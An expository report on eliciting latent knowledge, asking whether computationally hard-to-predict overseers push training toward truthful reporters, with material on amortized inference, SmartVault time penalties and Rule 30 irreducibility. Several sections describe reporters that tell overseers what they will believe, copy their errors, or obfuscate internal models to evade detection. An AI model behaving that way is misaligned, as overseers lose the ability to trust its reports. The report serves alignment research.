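# Oversight processes that cannot be predicted without running them: computational irreducibility and hardness arguments

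## What it means to predict an overseer without running it

Developers train many AI models to reproduce the answers of an overseer, which may be a person, a team, another model or a written procedure. A model that reproduces those answers perfectly may have learned either to report the truth or to forecast what the overseer will say, and the two differ only when the overseer is wrong. One proposed defense is to make forecasting the overseer require so much computation that truthful reporting is easier to learn. Arguments about this defense draw on complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require), cryptography, and Stephen Wolfram's claim that the outcomes of some processes can't be found without running them step by step. The defense fails if a trained model can guess the overseer's conclusion without repeating the overseer's reasoning.

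### Two reporters, one set of labels

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a human engineer labels pieces of code correct or incorrect, and developers train a model on the labels. Suppose every label is right. Then a model that learned whether code is correct and a model that learned what the engineer would write down fit the training data equally well. They differ when they are later given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to catch, which the first model will flag and the second will pass.

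*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) divides the trained system into a predictor and a reporter. The predictor forecasts observations, such as what a program will do when it runs in the code example, and may work out facts that the overseer cannot see. The reporter answers questions about the predictor's knowledge. The paper is also the source of the usual names for two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reads the answer off the predictor's knowledge, and a *human simulator* works out what the overseer would say. If the overseer never errs on the training set, both give the same answers there and get the same loss, the error score that training reduces. If the overseer does err, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistakes.

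Friedl and colleagues turned this into theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every model that does as well as possible under that training is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method may still produce the simulator. The second result doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also covers only methods that don't favor one equally capable model over another, which excludes methods that penalize a model for the computation behind its answers.

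The evidence from real models is mixed. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, note that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some but not all of its teacher's errors, and they expect systematic errors to persist. In one of their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model judged users' answers to one-digit additions. Training rewarded it for agreeing with the user, more so when the prompt described a suggestible evaluator. When the prompt then described an evaluator stricter than any in training, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, against 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs never learned to distinguish between evaluators. In the other six, a fairly small model learned to fit its verdicts to the evaluator described, which is at least a mild form of simulation.

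### The cheapest adequate guess

Christiano and colleagues considered a computation-time penalty, a training term that favors reporters using fewer operations. In a thought experiment about a guarded diamond, they hoped that a human simulator would have to redo a person's reasoning, while a direct translator could reuse inferences the predictor had already made.

A reporter only has to predict the overseer's verdict, and it can use a different method from the overseer's. Suppose the engineer spends an hour on each program, yet rejects nearly every program that contains a certain pattern and accepts nearly all the rest. A reporter that checks for the pattern will match the engineer's verdict on nearly every program, using only a few thousand operations. The relevant measure is the least computation needed to guess verdicts accurately enough to keep the training loss low, which may be far less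 than the overseer's own reasoning takes.

Training is very good at producing such guesses. Statisticians and cognitive scientists call the practice behind them amortized inference. *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2022) describes it as a large one-time computation, after which a single function application answers each query. *Amortized prediction* applies this to an overseer. The developers train the model once, and it then guesses each later verdict with little computation. If training takes 10^18 operations and the model goes on to answer a billion questions, training adds a billion operations per answer. A penalty on the operations a reporter uses while answering leaves these out, because they were done in advance and are shared across every input the model will ever see.

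People also seem to reuse their answer to one question when they answer a related one. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) asked 146 people to judge which officers in a military hierarchy had taken bribes. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, people's answers to the first helped predict their answers to the second (a modest correlation of 0.28). The correlation disappeared when the harder question came first. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster when the simple one had come first.

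Chess provides a much larger example. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations, to evaluate chess moves. They gave it 50 milliseconds for each legal move and collected 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take about 8,864 days to compute one after another. They then trained neural networks to predict these evaluations directly. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, chose its moves without explicit search and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Stockfish, given the same 50 milliseconds per legal move, solved 99.8%. Memorization cannot explain the network's result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training set.

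This result shows that training can stand in for search, but not that the network used fewer operations than Stockfish, because Ruoss and colleagues set computational efficiency aside. The network was also an imperfect copy, earning a rating of 2299 against other chess programs, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at the setting used for labeling. How much such a shortfall matters depends on how much error the training will tolerate, so any useful definition has to specify the tolerated error as a number.

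*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It treats a short correct answer from a well-trained model as amortized inference, meaning that the deliberation took place in training and one pass through the network gives a cached approximation of it.

### A working definition

Let F be the process that turns a question into the overseer's verdict, and let D be a distribution of questions. F *resists shortcuts* on D at budget t and error e if every predictor P that uses at most t operations disagrees with F on more than a fraction e of inputs from D:

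Pr[P(x) ≠ F(x)] > e, for x drawn from D.

Complexity theorists use nearly the same notion. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) defines a heuristic algorithm with error probability δ as one that gives the wrong answer on at most a fraction δ of inputs from a stated distribution. F resists shortcuts when no such algorithm runs within the budget.

The phrase "every predictor" includes predictors that took enormous effort to find, as it should, since training is such an effort. Bogdanov and Trevisan also treat a version of the theory that fits this situation, in which a separate circuit handles each input size and only the circuit's size counts, not the effort of designing it. The size must be limited because otherwise a predictor could store every answer in a giant table and look each one up with very little computation. The phrase also includes predictors that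 no real training run would find, so a process might fail the definition and still be safe in practice. Relying on that would be risky because training methods improve and might later find such a predictor.

Some invented numbers show how the three settings interact. Say the engineer's own reasoning costs a trillion operations per program, and programs come in three kinds. For easy programs, a thousand operations suffice to match the engineer's verdict. Medium programs take a million and hard ones a billion. With less than the required budget, no predictor does better than a coin flip. Ordinary code is 90% easy, 9% medium and 1% hard. Adversarial code, written to mislead, is 10% medium and 90% hard. The best possible predictor then has these error rates:

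| Budget t per verdict | Ordinary code | Adversarial code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 operations | 5% | 50% |
| 1 million operations | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1 billion operations | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a predictor may use at most a million operations and err on at most 1% of programs. On ordinary code, the engineer does not resist shortcuts, because some predictor within the operation limit errs on only 0.5% of programs. If the error limit is 0.1%, no such predictor exists and the engineer resists shortcuts. On adversarial code, the engineer resists shortcuts at both error limits, and would even at 40%. If the predictor may use a billion operations, the engineer no longer resists shortcuts in any of these cases, although a billion is only a thousandth of the operations the engineer uses.

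The budget applies to each input separately because a few slow inputs can distort an average running time, as Bogdanov and Trevisan explain. Suppose a method takes 400 steps on all but one of about a million inputs and a million steps on the last, for an average of about 401. If every running time is squared, which theorists regard as a mild slowdown, the typical input takes 160,000 steps, but the average rises to about 1.2 million, mostly because of the one slow input.

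### Worst-case and average-case hardness

In the example, every predictor limited to a million operations gets at least one program wrong, on ordinary code as well as adversarial code. Theorists call this *worst-case hardness*, meaning that every fast method fails on at least some inputs. *Average-case hardness* is stronger. It means that every fast method fails on a sizeable share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. With a million operations, predicting the engineer's verdicts is average-case hard on adversarial code, where the best predictor gets 45% wrong, but not on ordinary code.

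Average-case hardness is the relevant kind for training, because the loss is an average over the training examples. A human simulator that errs on one program in two hundred incurs very little extra loss. Hardness on adversarial code doesn't help either if the developers train on ordinary code, because the simulator will already have been accurate during training while using little compute.

Worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for some problems. Bogdanov and Trevisan list certain lattice problems (geometric puzzles about grids of points in many dimensions) for which the two are equivalent, and the same holds for some very large classes of problems. Whether it holds for NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, is unknown. In October 2026, *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues) still described the question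 as central, and it remains open even for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems built on top of NP. Shuichi Hirahara proved the best general result for the hierarchy in 2021. If every problem in it is easy on average, then each has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n/log n)) on inputs of length n, which is only a little better than exponential. So a proof that an overseer is hard to predict in the worst case does not by itself protect a training run. That also requires an argument that the overseer is hard to predict on the distribution the developers actually use.

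Cryptographers need a problem to be hard in almost every case, which is a stricter requirement than being hard on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan recount Adi Shamir's observation that a code is insecure if an attacker can quickly break even the easiest 1% of keys. A few easy cases are probably tolerable in an overseer, because the reporter must still answer the others. But a reporter can mix its methods, simulating the overseer wherever that takes little compute and translating elsewhere. If the easy cases include a whole category of question, the reporter may have permanently learned to simulate on that category.

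### Chance and cost

An overseer can also be unpredictable because its verdicts are random, rather than hard to compute. If the engineer settles each verdict by flipping a coin, no predictor of any size can match more than half the verdicts on average. But a predictor can state the odds, 50% either way, in a single operation. Under the usual scoring rule for probabilities, stating those odds gives an average loss of ln 2, about 0.69, per question. No reporter can do better, including the direct translator. Randomness therefore raises the loss of both reporters by the same amount and does not make training favor either one.

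*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two reasons why someone might know a computer's program but not its output. The output might depend on a coin toss that nobody has seen, in which case thinking will not help. Or it might depend on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd. Someone who has not computed the digit can again do no better than 50%, but computing it reduces the expected loss from 0.69 to zero. A defense that relies on prediction taking a lot of computation needs a gap of this kind between the accuracy of a quick guess and the accuracy that more computation makes possible.

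This kind of unpredictability depends on who is guessing. In *Randomness and Computation*, Goldreich imagines Bob trying to call the same coin toss in four situations: before the toss; while the coin is in the air; while it is in the air, with precise instruments whose readings he cannot process in time; and with those instruments connected to a powerful computer. He has a real chance of beating 50% only in the fourth. Amortized prediction can put a reporter in that fourth situation by doing much of the processing before the toss.

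An overseer that takes a long time to run may still be predictable to an observer with much less computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm learns to predict the results of long computations well before it could run them, as long as the results follow a pattern that a reasonably fast program can generate. When it finds no pattern, it relies on frequencies, so it assigns a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

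When an overseer's judgment is partly random, F is best read as the probability of each verdict, and the error e as the distance between the predicted and true probabilities.

### Four conditions for a protected overseer

The following sections test each case against four conditions, which are this report's own summary and are not taken from any single source.

1. **Cheap prediction fails on the training cases.** The overseer resists shortcuts on the distribution the developers train on, at a budget and an error that matter to the training.
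2. **The developers can still afford the labels.** At an hour each, 100,000 verdicts from an engineer would take about fifty working years.
3. **The verdicts still carry information about the question asked.** An engineer who answered according to distant digits of π might be very hard to predict and would reveal nothing about the code.
4. **The direct translator matches the labels at lower cost than any simulator.** Making simulation expensive is useless if translation costs more.

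Conditions 1 and 4 are compatible because they concern systems with different inputs. Condition 1 covers predictors that start from what the overseer sees, while condition 4 compares reporters that may also read the predictor's internal state. Without this difference the conditions would conflict, since a direct translator is itself a way of predicting the labels and would fail if every predictor within the compute budget failed. The predictor has already computed what the code does to make its own forecasts, and the penalty counts only the reporter's additional operations. Translating the predictor's state into human terms can still take a lot of computation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, and in those cases a penalty on computation pushes training toward the simulator.

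## Penalizing computation time in the SmartVault problem

Christiano and colleagues set out the computation-time penalty in a thought experiment about a building called the SmartVault. It protects a diamond with sensors and actuators (motors, locks and other moving parts) that are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor uses a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the video the camera would record next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

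The video can look good even if the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might leave a fake on the pedestal or put a picture of the room in front of the camera. In these cases, the predictor can forecast the video reliably only if its calculations somehow reflect the fake or the picture. The developers therefore add a reporter and ask it whether the diamond is still there. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything that happens.

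To compare possible reporters, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which nodes stand for facts and arrows show which facts influence which, with probabilities attached. Inference means fixing the values of the observed nodes and computing the probabilities of the others. The human's net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports the matching value from the human's net. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and performs inference in the human's net, as a person watching the screen would.

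Christiano and colleagues don't expect real networks to be this tidy. They want a training method that works no matter how the predictor makes its predictions, so they reject any method that fails in even one plausible case.

### From complexity to time

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the loss can't separate them. The developers can add a penalty that depends on how the reporter is built or how it runs:

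total = loss + λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. When two reporters have equal losses, training favors the one with the smaller penalty.

Christiano and colleagues first considered a penalty on complexity, the amount of information needed to specify the reporter. A simulator has to contain the human's whole model of the world, while a translator needs only the rules that connect human concepts to the predictor's nodes, which seems shorter. But the length of those rules depends on how the predictor represents the world. A rule for counting the people in a room may be fairly short if the predictor uses rigid bodies, longer if it uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. Nothing obvious limits this growth, and the simulator stays the same size because the human's model doesn't change, so the simulator is the simpler reporter once the predictor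 is large enough.

A penalty on computation time seems at first to fail in the same way. If the predictor's net has 10^13 nodes, a translator may have to consult a great many of them to answer one question. Consider an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of moving objects. A translator has to match an object's exact pattern cell by cell, so its work grows in proportion to the pattern's size. Christiano and colleagues, who give this example, assume that human inference from the coarse counts grows more slowly. Simulating the human is then faster than translating if the objects are large enough.

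The amount a translator can save over a simulator is capped for complexity but not for computation time. The complexity saving is at most the length of the human's model, which the simulator has to store, however large the predictor grows. But a simulator that tries to get hard questions right may spend as much computation on inference as the developers can supply, and the translator may avoid most of that work by reading off conclusions the predictor has already reached. Christiano gave this explanation to a reader who had asked why reusing the predictor's work wouldn't help equally with complexity. He didn't think the difference was absolute, because people with AI assistance might also come to have much more complex models of the world.

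The argument therefore depends on what the simulator has to imitate. Simulating one person who glances at a screen takes a fixed amount of computation, and translating from a large enough predictor will take more. A time penalty can favor the translator only if the simulator needs a great deal of inference to match the labels.

### Inference that is hard for the simulator alone

Some inference problems are certainly too hard for a simulator. If the camera shows a page of encrypted text, neither a person nor a simulator could recover the message in a reasonable time without the key. But the predictor can't decrypt the page either, so the translator has no finished inference to reuse. Christiano and colleagues write that a hard case based on encryption "could stump both of them."

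The developers instead need questions that a simulator can answer only by doing a lot of inference that the predictor has already done in forecasting the video. Somebody must also be able to supply the correct labels. Christiano remarked that a real proposal would have to describe how to produce data containing arbitrarily hard inference problems, but he and his colleagues had no method for this. For practical use, they suggested that highly skilled labelers devise inputs case by case that are as demanding as possible for a simulator and easy for anyone who knows what really happened.

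Translation must also be the most efficient way to save time. A simulator might get faster by skipping the parts of the human's model that rarely affect an answer, or replacing long inferences with rules of thumb. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this and left open whether a clever dataset could rule it out, though they thought the time penalty offered much more hope than their earlier ideas. They would have accepted a weaker result, in which the best reporter under the penalty uses direct translation somewhere inside it, even if it sometimes answers dishonestly. Other methods might then extract the translator.

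### Where the winner changes

An example with invented numbers shows how a penalty on operations affects which reporter training selects. The loss is the fraction of training answers that differ from the labels. A full simulator reproduces the overseer's reasoning, including its mistakes. A fast simulator predicts the overseer's verdict from surface patterns. The translator answers truthfully, so it disagrees with the 0.1% of labels that are wrong.

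| Reporter | Disagreement with labels | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | 0% | 1 billion |
| Translator | 0.1% | 1 million |
| Cheap simulator | 1% | 10,000 |

Adding λ times the number of operations to the loss gives these totals, of which the lowest wins:

| λ | Full simulator | Translator | Cheap simulator | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-13 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | Full simulator |
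| 10^-10 | 0.1000 | 0.0011 | 0.0100 | Translator |
| 10^-7 | 100 | 0.1010 | 0.0110 | Cheap simulator |

The winner changes where two totals are equal. For the full simulator and the translator, that means

λ × 10^9 = 0.001 + λ × 10^6, so λ ≈ 10^-12.

For the translator and the cheap simulator,

0.001 + λ × 10^6 = 0.01 + λ × 10^4, so λ ≈ 9 × 10^-9.

Training favors the translator when λ is between these two values. Below 10^-12, it favors the full simulator, because copying the overseer's mistakes reduces the loss by more than the extra computation adds. Above 9 × 10^-9, it favors the low-compute simulator, because the savings in computation outweigh its errors. If the labels contained no mistakes, as Christiano and colleagues assume, the translator would beat the full simulator at any positive λ.

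Suppose the developers make the overseer's reasoning a thousand times longer, so that the full simulator needs a trillion operations. The lower limit on λ falls from 10^-12 to 10^-15, but the upper limit stays the same, because the fast simulator doesn't repeat that reasoning. If training found a fast simulator that disagreed with only 0.11% of labels, the upper limit would fall to about 10^-10. At 0.1%, the fast simulator would beat the translator at every positive λ. If a larger predictor meant that the translator needed 2 trillion operations, even the trillion-operation full simulator would be both faster and closer to the labels, so the translator could never win.

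The skeptical essay *Musings on the Speed Prior* considers the extreme case of large λ, where the best reporter is a lookup table that stores every training answer and is useless on anything new. Milder time penalties can also damage generalization. For example, if a model is trained on spheres that bounce around in a box and mostly hit their near neighbors, a speed penalty favors a program that checks only for collisions between neighbors, which fails once the spheres mix. A complexity penalty instead favors one general rule for every pair of spheres. Penalizing both time and complexity may still favor the simulator over the translator, if the translator's added complexity outweighs its advantage in speed. *Musings on the Speed Prior* still concludes that a bias toward speed would probably improve safety, perhaps while reducing capability somewhat.

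### Two refinements of the penalty

So far the penalty has counted only the reporter's own operations. Christiano and colleagues also considered counting the predictor's work in computing whatever the reporter reads. A simulator needs the whole predicted video, which the predictor computes last. A translator reporting whether the diamond is in the room at a certain moment needs the predictor's calculations only up to that moment.

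The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor's calculations reach the tampering, they imply that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. Here, predicting what people will believe takes less computation than finding out whether the diamond is safe, even though the penalty also covers the predictor's work.

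"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that time penalties might be more promising if combined with a check that compares a reporter's answers across many inputs and penalizes patterns that make no sense. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber, and actions with a certain innocent-looking feature lead to camera tampering 49% of the time, though people would put the chance at 1%. The diamond then looks safe in about half the cases with that feature. A simulator has to explain those cases as a person would, and so treats a successful defense and tampering as equally likely. It therefore reports each in about 25% of all cases with the feature, but almost never reports both together. If the two reports were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defense in 1%, and its two reports are unrelated.

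To hide this pattern, a simulator would have to learn where human expectations go wrong, which might require running the predictor on many inputs for every answer. That would be very slow, so a time penalty would strongly disfavor the simulator. But Christiano and colleagues found a possible way to avoid the extra work. If the human's net has size N and the predictor's has size 10^12 × N, an intermediate model of size 2N might be enough to find the human's errors. Running that model many times would still take much less computation than translating. They considered this objection far from conclusive and thought that some other consistency check might give the translator a large advantage.

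### Better-informed overseers

The developers can also make simulation harder by improving the source of the labels. In one of Christiano and colleagues' proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing, and concludes that the camera is working. The answer from a reporter that simulates the observer doesn't match the operator's label, while the translator's answer does.

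A better simulator can recover by checking for all hundred flaws. It then does the best inference it can with human ideas, instead of imitating an actual observer. The time penalty might help, because the simulator has to search for the flaw, while the translator can look up the one the predictor's forecast already depends on. The translator saves little time with a hundred flaws, but it could save much more in general, since the number of ideas an operator might use can grow exponentially.

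The operator's plans are still limited to what people understand. A more capable AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a physical effect in its transistors unknown to humans. Even a simulator that checked every human idea would then report that nothing was wrong.

AI assistants could teach people about such effects, through debate between AI systems or by other means. Christiano and colleagues argue that this could fail even if the assistants are honest and capable, because training a network directly may take less computation than any process people can follow to acquire some kinds of knowledge. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take far more computation to train. If the developers can use only slightly more computation than the vault's AI required,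 their assistants may never teach people everything the predictor has learned.

AI assistance should at least increase the computation needed to simulate the overseer. The Alignment Research Center, which published the SmartVault paper, considered this in 2022 when it reviewed 197 proposals for solving the problem. The center usually assumes that the simulator already imitates a person whose AI assistants were trained by people with AI assistants, and so on. It acknowledged that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex to be learned, but said that showing this would require a new argument about why the simulator is complex and how to ensure that the complexity matters for predicting the training labels. If a week of assisted research usually leads to the same verdict that a quick look would suggest, a reporter that guesses from the quick look will lose very little accuracy.

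### Simple and complex labels

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed using the difference between an ordinary overseer and an assisted one. His calculation measured complexity in bits, but it relied on one model being unable to simulate another of the same size.

Suppose a network's model of the world takes about a trillion bits to specify. Rules for answering truthfully take another 10,000 bits, because they must connect the world model to human language. Rules for predicting what a person will say take only 1,000, because the world model already includes people who use language. A penalty on complexity alone would therefore favor the rules for predicting people, which are 9,000 bits shorter.

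Christiano's remedy was a network with two outputs, or heads, one that answers truthfully and one that predicts people's answers. Training first specifies the heads and part of the world model. It then fills in the rest, including how people use language, on the condition that the heads agree on a small set of trustworthy labels. Only about one in 2^10,000 possible models of people describes language use that would make the heads agree, so the condition supplies 10,000 bits of information about people that the network would otherwise have to store. Specifying the two heads takes 11,000 bits. After subtracting the 10,000 saved, the total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for a network that only predicts people.

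To break the tie, Christiano introduced two ways of producing labels. In the simple process, a person answers the question. In the complex process, the developers gather camera footage, other people's answers and computer records, and use AI systems to help find the right answer. They then add to the training data some cases in which the complex process has caught an error in the simple one. A head that predicts the simple process gets these cases wrong, so the remaining candidates are the truthful head and a head that predicts the complex process. Christiano supposed that specifying the head that predicts the complex process would take 2,000 bits.

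| Head trained on all the labels | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Predicts simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Truthful | Predicts complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts complex process | Predicts complex process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |

The truthful network wins by 1,000 bits. That margin comes entirely from assuming that the complex process takes more bits to predict than the simple one. It also requires that a network predicting the complex process with one head and the simple process with the other saves fewer than 1,000 bits from their agreement. Christiano admitted that these assumptions were somewhat heroic.

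He expected the complex process to take more bits because its AI assistants could be as large as the model in training. A model can't easily contain or run another model of its own size, so it would have to predict the assistants' conclusions indirectly, perhaps by working out the equilibrium of a game among several such models. The instructions for doing so would take extra bits. His biggest worry was that a head predicting the simple process might need equally complex tricks to run efficiently, which would eliminate the 1,000-bit advantage.

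Another problem is that a model that can't simulate its equal may still guess what its equal will conclude, much as the chess network guessed Stockfish's evaluations without searching. Christiano's margin holds only if a head that guesses well enough to match the labels takes more bits to specify than a head that predicts the simple process.

### The obfuscated simulator

Computational hardness can also work against the developers. Some entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed detecting simulators by their contents. A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so reading its internal activity should help a second network predict human behavior. Training could then penalize any reporter that helps the second network do this.

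The center's counterexample is a simulator whose human model is too scrambled for anything else to use. Its extreme example is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic way of rewriting a program to hide how it works, which many researchers think is possible. The second network could then do essentially nothing with the reporter except ask it questions and read the answers. Weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat the particular proposals in the contest. Unscrambling the simulator could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so the proposed penalty couldn't distinguish the simulator from a translator.

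A disguise adds operations, which a time penalty would count against the reporter. In the invented example, if the disguise made the fast simulator ten times slower, at 100,000 operations per answer, the translator's upper limit on λ would rise only from about 9 × 10^-9 to 10^-8. If it made the simulator a hundred times slower, the simulator would take as long as the translator and match fewer labels, so it would lose at every λ. The counterexample therefore works best when simulation is much faster than translation before any disguise is added, as the center assumes. It shows that such a reporter could exist and score well, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

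### Work from 2026

No one appears to have tested the speed argument directly on trained networks, and two closely related papers from 2026 address other parts of the problem. Friedl and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem doesn't cover penalties on computation, also assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world. This sets aside differences in how much computation inference takes, and a time penalty depends on those differences.

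The method of Harris and colleagues, which describes the evaluator in each training prompt, needs no time penalty. In an experiment on political bias, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on slanted answers, each labeled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then gave the model the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. An automated judge gave it an even-handedness score of 64.8%. Models trained on the same answers scored 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels, so the content of the labels mattered. But the original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the correct labels prevented only a little under half of the drop seen without labels.

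The Alignment Research Center had objected to a similar idea in 2022. The idea was to train a reporter on labels from a series of increasingly careful overseers, tag each label with its overseer's level, and then ask for a level beyond any in the data. The easiest way to fit such data may be to model how people produced the labels at each level. A reporter that did this could behave badly when asked for a level that the labeling process could never have produced. Asking for an unbiased political answer is a fairly mild test of this, because the model could already give even-handed answers before the slanted training. The SmartVault problem requires an overseer who would notice tampering that no person understands, and no labels from such an overseer exist.

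## Cellular automata and computational irreducibility

A computation-time penalty helps only if no fast guess matches the overseer's verdicts. Stephen Wolfram's standard examples of processes that may have no shortcut come from elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, a cell's new color depends only on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can be colored in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each of these colorings, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

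### Rule 90 and Rule 30 by hand

Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbors was black. Rule 30 is only slightly more complicated. If a cell or its right neighbor was black, the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's previous color, and otherwise it copies that color.

From a single black cell, Rule 30 gives 111 after one step. To find the next row, pad this one with white cells to get 0011100, and apply the rule to the middle five:

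- The first is white, but its right neighbor is black, so it becomes the opposite of its white left neighbor: black.
- The second is black and its left neighbor is white, so it stays black.
- The third and fourth are black with black left neighbors, so both turn white.
- The fifth is white, and so is its right neighbor, so it copies its black left neighbor.

The new row is 11001. The table continues both rules from the same start, and the middle digit of each row is the cell directly below the starting cell.

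| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd exactly when one of those two is odd and the other even, which is Rule 90 with odd numbers as black cells. The cell x places to the right of center at step t is therefore black if t + x is even and the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+x)/2) is odd, and white otherwise.

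By a theorem of Lucas, C(t, k) is odd exactly when every power of two in the binary form of k also appears in that of t. At step 1,000, t is 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. Forty places to the right of center, k is 520, or 512 + 8. Both powers appear in t, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 521, which also needs a 1, so the cell is white. Simulating the automaton to that point takes about a million cell updates, while this test compares two ten-digit binary numbers. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (Nersissian, 2026) describes the same digit test for Rule 60, which adds each cell to its left neighbor.

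If p, q and r are the values of three neighboring cells from left to right, Rule 30 sets the new value of the middle cell to p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Without the product qr, it would be Rule 150, which has a full algebraic theory. Nobody has found anything comparable for Rule 30.

Parts of the Rule 30 pattern do have formulas. In a companion paper, Nersissian's *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), the cell seven places in from the right edge at step n is

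C(n+10, 14) + C(n+1, 9) + C(n, 16) modulo 2,

which repeats every 32 steps. Every diagonal at a fixed distance from that edge repeats in this way. But the center cell at step n lies n places in, so each step down the center column needs the formula for a deeper diagonal. The diagonals' periods grow without limit, and finding a formula can take far more work than evaluating it.

### Wolfram's claim and a formal definition

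In a 1985 paper in *Physical Review Letters*, Wolfram conjectured that there is usually no shortcut for predicting what a complicated system will do. He called systems without such a shortcut *computationally irreducible*, and made the idea a main theme of *A New Kind of Science* (2002). In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), he wrote that there is no way to "significantly reduce the amount of computational work" needed to determine what such a system does.

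Computational irreducibility is harder to define than it looks, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) explain in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Requiring every method of finding row n to pass through all the earlier rows would be too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each row in turn and correct only the last. That program would never produce the automaton's actual earlier rows, but it would hardly be a shortcut.

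Zwirn and Delahaye also considered measuring how long the shortest program for each row takes to run. This measure fails when the outputs are yes or no, as an overseer's verdicts often are, because a program that prints a single 0 or 1 is always short and quick. The difficulty therefore has to lie in finding one program that gives the right answer for every n.

Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition calls a process irreducible if every program that computes its nth state is an approximation of the simulation. A program counts as an approximation if, while computing the nth state, it records data for steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, from which a second program can recover each row in much less than the simulation's average time per step. They proved that no program can compute the nth state of an irreducible process faster, in order of growth, than the simulation.

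The definition doesn't identify any irreducible automata. In 2023, *Explaining Emergence*, which restates the definition, still listed a proof for Rule 110 as future work.

Irreducibility also concerns a single program that works for every n, which still allows amortized prediction, where someone does the computation once and others reuse the results. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of Rule 30's center column. Simulating them directly takes about 10^18 cell updates, but the results fit in 125 megabytes, and anyone can now look up a cell almost instantly, even if Rule 30 is irreducible. A table like this is possible because the only input is a number up to a billion, whereas nobody could tabulate every program an engineer might have to review.

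### The Rule 30 prize problems

In 2019, Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about Rule 30's center column, starting from one black cell. Does it ever become periodic? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the nth cell take at least on the order of n operations? All three appear to remain open. MathWorld's *Rule 30* describes the prizes and mentions no winner.

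The periodicity question has seen the most progress. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) gives a new proof that no column ever settles on one color if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. If those cells all lie within w places of the center, the center column can begin with at most w + 2 cells of the same color. In Rule 90, by contrast, the center column stays white forever if the starting row has black cells one place to each side of the center. Condrey's method doesn't rule out a column that eventually alternates between the two colors, so the prize question remains open.

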